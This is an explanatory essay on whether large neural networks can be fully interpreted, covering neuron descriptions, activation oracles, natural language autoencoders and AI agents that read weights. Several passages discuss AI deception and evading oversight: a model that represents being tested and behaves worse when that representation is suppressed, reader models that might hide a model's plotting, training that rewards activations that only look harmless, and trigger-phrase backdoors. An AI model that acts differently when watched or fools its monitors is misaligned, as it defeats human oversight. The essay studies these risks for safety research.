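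A person could therefore read the list of parts, but she would still not know how they work together. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, and any neuron can affect any neuron in a later layer. The number of such pairs is

(48 × 47 / 2) × 6,400² ≈ 46 billion

At 15 words per pair, reading about them all would take 46 million hours, or 23,000 working years.

Nearly every pair has some connection. Leaving normalisation aside, the direct effect of an earlier neuron on a later one depends on how far the direction the first writes to the residual stream lines up with the direction the second reads from it:

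strength = w_out · w_in

Two such directions are almost never exactly at right angles, so the strength is rarely zero. But all 46 billion strengths follow from fewer than a billion weights, so a list of the pairs would be nearly 50 times as long as the part of the network it describes.

This rules out reading the network by explaining every neuron and then every pair. The network could still be readable, because most pairs may barely interact. If each neuron had only 20 links that mattered, there would be about six million such links, and one person could read descriptions of them all in three years. The number 20 is invented, though, and the whole estimate depends on it.

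Larger models have longer lists. inneratom-ai's measurements imply that the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, whose descriptions would take some 1,300 hours to read. The model needs about 286,000 of those neurons for a typical token, so a person following one prediction neuron by neuron would read for about 286 hours before getting to any interactions.

### Software that nobody knows whole

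The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and no one person knows them all. Teams can still maintain it because a programmer can usually change one part without studying the rest. David Parnas explained what makes this possible in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), using a small program that prints an alphabetical index of the lines in a text.

Parnas divided the program in two ways. The first division had a module for each processing step, such as reading the text, sorting it and printing the index. These modules all used the stored text directly, so a programmer who wanted to store it differently had to change nearly all of them. In the second division, one module stored the text and the others could access it only through that module's functions, so the same change affected only that module. Parnas concluded that each module should hide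 a design decision from the others, and that the interface between them should reveal as little as possible.

A trained network meets some of the conditions that software teams rely on. Its order of execution is fixed, each neuron passes on a single number, and anyone can run a part on its own and record everything it does. But the network resembles Parnas's first division more than his second, because every layer can use whatever earlier layers wrote to the residual stream. Nobody has written down what each part is supposed to deliver to the others. Even the bracket counter in Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse model had hundreds of connections to the rest of the network.

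Parnas also noted that his two divisions could produce the same program once a computer had assembled them. They would differ only in the versions people use to understand and change it. So even well-designed modules can disappear from the version that runs, which is the only version a neural network has. Failing to find modules in the weights therefore doesn't prove that no modular account exists, but someone might have to invent a good division instead of recovering one.

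### AI systems as readers

Dai's guess was about human readers, but AI systems can read much faster. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) observes that interpretability methods already produce far more material than anyone can read. Inspecting it is repetitive, so an AI agent (a language model that plans and runs experiments by itself) could help even if it were no better at this than a person.

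Cammarata thinks reading the whole network may be easier than reading only the parts that matter most. In the essay that thezvi discusses, he compares interpretability to a crossword, in which every answer narrows down its neighbours. This would help a lot if wrong descriptions contradicted their neighbours. But a vague description such as "formal writing" would fit with almost anything, so an agent could fill in much of the crossword with compatible but uninformative answers.

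OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) reported that GPT-4 described neurons less well than people did. More capable models wrote better descriptions, and asking GPT-4 to look for counterexamples also helped. The Decoder reported that the method worked less well when explaining larger models. By November 2026, Tigges and colleagues had agents that wrote descriptions which could replace a neuron's strong activations and repair most of the damage from removing the neuron.

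Agents that explain whole circuits are harder to score, because there is often no agreed answer. The system in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examines one component at a time, designs its own experiments and revises its hypothesis. Its explanations seemed to match ones written by people, but the study found that this agreement hid problems with the evaluation. Human explanations are an unreliable standard, since two groups gave different explanations of the networks that combine permutations. An agent may also have read about a famous circuit during training, and could repeat the published answer without learning anything from its experiments.

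In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT published a report on what they call weight-space programming, in which a language model reads and edits the weights of another network. ITHome's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」* describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used this method to repair a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. On mathematics problems, the small model tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space, as it did in 85 of 96 initial attempts. Astra could inspect and edit the weights with Python and run the model on practice problems a limited number of times. It traced the repetition to a direction that two MLP layers were writing to the residual stream, and changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

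Astra found and fixed a bug without a complete description of the model, but it didn't teach the model mathematics. When Takehi's team tried the same thing on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck in loops, the best score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7%.

Takehi's team also reported that Astra could look at the weights of a small network and name the game it had learned to play. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) notes that others reproduced this with Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 and showed that the result depended on intact weights. Critics doubted that the models were really reading raw weights and questioned how much such reading helps predict an edit's effect. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), Opus 5.5 received the weights of small image classifiers as plain text and had no tools. It did local arithmetic accurately and recovered some real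 structure.

*Computation, not weight access* compares agents that can calculate with a network's weights to agents that can calculate only with its predictions. It attributes the agents' success more to computation than to weight access. An auditor who only needs to know how a network behaves might not care about the difference. But an agent that works out the behaviour by trying inputs has not read the mechanism, and would miss anything those inputs didn't trigger.

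*WeightBench* (2026) has ten tasks in which the agent may not run the network at all, which rules out such experiments. One is to find the induction heads in a transformer without its tables for converting tokens to numbers and back. Another is to compare a model's weights before and after further training and work out what concept it learned. The tasks have reference solutions, which makes scoring easier, but an agent can find an induction head without understanding the rest of the transformer. A harder test would use networks in which someone already knows what every unit does. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* suggests that language models might eventually write such networks.

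Astra is thousands of times larger than the models it repaired. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* (2026) cautions that a full understanding of frontier models is still a long way off.

### Turning activations into sentences

Some researchers train a language model to put activations directly into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes one such model, called an activation oracle, which answers questions about what another model is representing. The oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small amount of extra training. Researchers run the original model on a text, record the residual stream at one layer, and insert the activations into the oracle's prompt, one for each token. Then they ask the oracle a question in ordinary English.

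Training an oracle requires questions whose answers the researchers know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this with two language models. The first turns an activation h into a written explanation z, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone:

z = V(h)
ĥ = R(z)

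Training reduces the average of |h − ĥ|², the squared error between an activation h and its reconstruction ĥ. The setup resembles a sparse autoencoder with English text in place of the list of features. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the method is indirect because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so researchers can't check an explanation directly.

The explanations helped researchers at Anthropic find the training data that caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to sometimes answer English questions in other languages. In a separate test, agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with access to the explanations did better than those using other methods, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

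But an explanation can lead to a good reconstruction and still be false. If V wrote "Paris" for every activation about Berlin, and R learned to convert "Paris" back into the activation for Berlin, the training score would be just as good. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make this less likely by first training both models on plausible descriptions written by Claude, but some of Claude's guesses may then survive in the explanations. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a test for this, in which Claude adds praise for Carthage to the initial descriptions. If the finished autoencoder's explanations still contain that praise, they depend partly on the descriptions used at the start of training.

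*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) uses two rules of thumb to decide which claims to believe. Claims about the general theme are more often right than specific ones, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that appear once. By the first rule, a researcher should be more confident that a passage made the model represent a medical emergency than that it made the model represent a particular drug.

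Oracles also give made-up answers, and they provide no measure of confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared ways to estimate confidence, using models that had learned a secret word that never appeared in their output. If an auditor could list the possible words, having the oracle score each one worked best. Otherwise, the best guide was how well 20 sampled answers agreed. But agreement can't reveal an error that the oracle makes consistently. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes oracles that can fail to report particular concepts even when the activations represent them.

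Correct answers can also be less informative than they seem, because an oracle may reconstruct the text from the activations and then answer as any reader of the text would. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, call this a confound that makes oracles hard to evaluate. Their changes to the training improved the oracles' abilities only marginally. In an informal test in *Activation Oracles* (2025), a model described the film *Her* and got three of 14 details wrong. The oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, two of which were wrong, but asking the model follow-up questions worked about as well.

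*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses separate models to reconstruct the source text from an activation and to answer questions about the reconstruction, which a person can also inspect. The method recovered the gist of a text up to 17.1 percentage points more often than the best alternative, and details up to 9.3 points more often. This separation makes the answers easier to trust, but they are largely about the text.

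For someone who wants pseudocode, all of these methods work like a debugger that prints the values of variables while a program runs. They can show that a model is representing France, but not which weights produce that representation. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* similarly objects that the interpreter is itself a black box and can't show how it arrives at its interpretations.

### Who checks the reader?

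None of these readers meets Filan's condition that people must verify any machine-learning system before using it to read a network. An activation oracle is as large as the model it reads, so verifying the oracle would be at least as hard as reading the model without it.

Filan suggested that people could verify a small reader, use it to help verify a larger one, and continue from there. The first stage is difficult because, although researchers have fully decoded networks that can add or sort, nobody has fully decoded one that can explain another network. Later readers might also miss whatever the earlier ones missed, and errors accumulate quickly over many stages.

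A less demanding option is to check the reader's claims. If an agent writes a proof that a network reaches some accuracy, a simple program can check the proof, so nobody has to trust the agent. Such checks, like the prediction tests for neuron descriptions, catch false claims, but they miss a dangerous mechanism that the agent leaves out of its report. To catch omissions, developers would have to require that the descriptions together reproduce the whole network's behaviour, which is Filan's original test of faithfulness.

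Omissions are a particular concern when the reader is a copy of the model it reads. Astral Codex Ten points out the obvious flaw in asking a copy of a model whether the model is plotting against its developers. A different model may be safer but may understand the activations less well. It is also unsafe to keep training a model until the reader finds nothing alarming. Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, worries that this would reward models for activations that merely look harmless to the reader.

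### Must anyone read the whole?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that compressing a large model into human terms is probably hopeless. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph at a time. If a paragraph could explain the model, they reason, someone could probably build a much smaller model that did the same job. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago.

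A paragraph is too strict a limit, because no large program would meet it either. Filan wanted a hierarchy of descriptions in which a person reads one level at a time. But the argument about size still partly holds for a description of 4.6 million words. As plain text, the descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons would take up about 28 megabytes, while the model's 1.5 billion weights would take up about 750 megabytes even if each were rounded to four bits. So the descriptions can't contain everything in the weights.

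Some of what a short description leaves out may be data that nobody needs to read. A program that looks up telephone numbers can be a page long, and a programmer can understand it without reading the millions of entries in its directory. A model's knowledge of capital cities might be similar. Hendrycks and Hiscott's best reply is that compression keeps the general patterns and loses the exceptions, which are often where the risks are. If a model behaved badly only when given a particular phrase, that phrase could be one entry in a very large table.

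They also compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing molecules. The comparison is weak because averaging relies on air molecules being much alike, and two neurons can do completely different jobs. The sceptics' historical evidence is stronger. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replied to sceptics in general that the number of success stories was rising fast. Gao and colleagues' bracket counter, which let them predict new errors, is a later success, though in a small model built to be readable.

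Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, and use them to make models more honest or harder to attack. Nanda (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also turned away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely, and toward problems on the path to safe AGI. The team would measure its progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for a safety goal and can be tested on current models. It advised researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and to invent new ones only if those failed.

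Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become a "big convert to probes". A probe is a direction v in activation space. Researchers find it by comparing activations from examples with and without some property, and the score v · h then estimates how strongly that property is present in a new activation h. A developer can use a probe without knowing how the model computes the property or what the rest of the network does. The podcast's host, Robert Wiblin, summed up Nanda's view by writing that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

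Nanda's change of mind is evidence for Dai's view, since Nanda fully decoded a network himself and would have liked the larger project to succeed. It is weaker evidence that large networks are impossible to read, because a team that expects powerful AI soon has good reason to prefer methods that work now.

Whether partial understanding is enough depends on what a developer wants to know. She needs only one correct finding to show that a model has some property. Anthropic, for instance, used a probe to check whether Claude Mythos Preview represented that it was being tested. Astral Codex Ten reports that it did so in 8–17% of cases, depending on the experiment, and that suppressing the representation modestly increased some kinds of bad behaviour. Anthropic could learn this without reading the rest of the model. But nobody knows whether the suppression removed 1% of the model's awareness of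 being tested or all of it, because the model may also represent it in ways the probe doesn't detect.

To rule out a hidden behaviour, a developer has to account for every place where it could be. Suppose she had perfect descriptions of 97% of GPT-2 XL's neurons. The other 3% would be 9,216 neurons, as many as in 18 of the networks that learned addition modulo 113. The neurons that nobody can describe are probably the strangest ones, rather than a random sample.

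Even complete and readable code can hide something. In 2024, a trusted contributor planted a backdoor in xz, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. An engineer discovered it only after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual.

Filan's proposal expected developers to deploy the network reconstructed from the pseudocode, which gives them another way to deal with the unread 3%. They could delete the neurons that nobody can describe, along with anything hidden in them, and accept the loss of performance. They would still have to show that the remaining neurons have no function beyond the one described, including any that appears only when several of them fire together.
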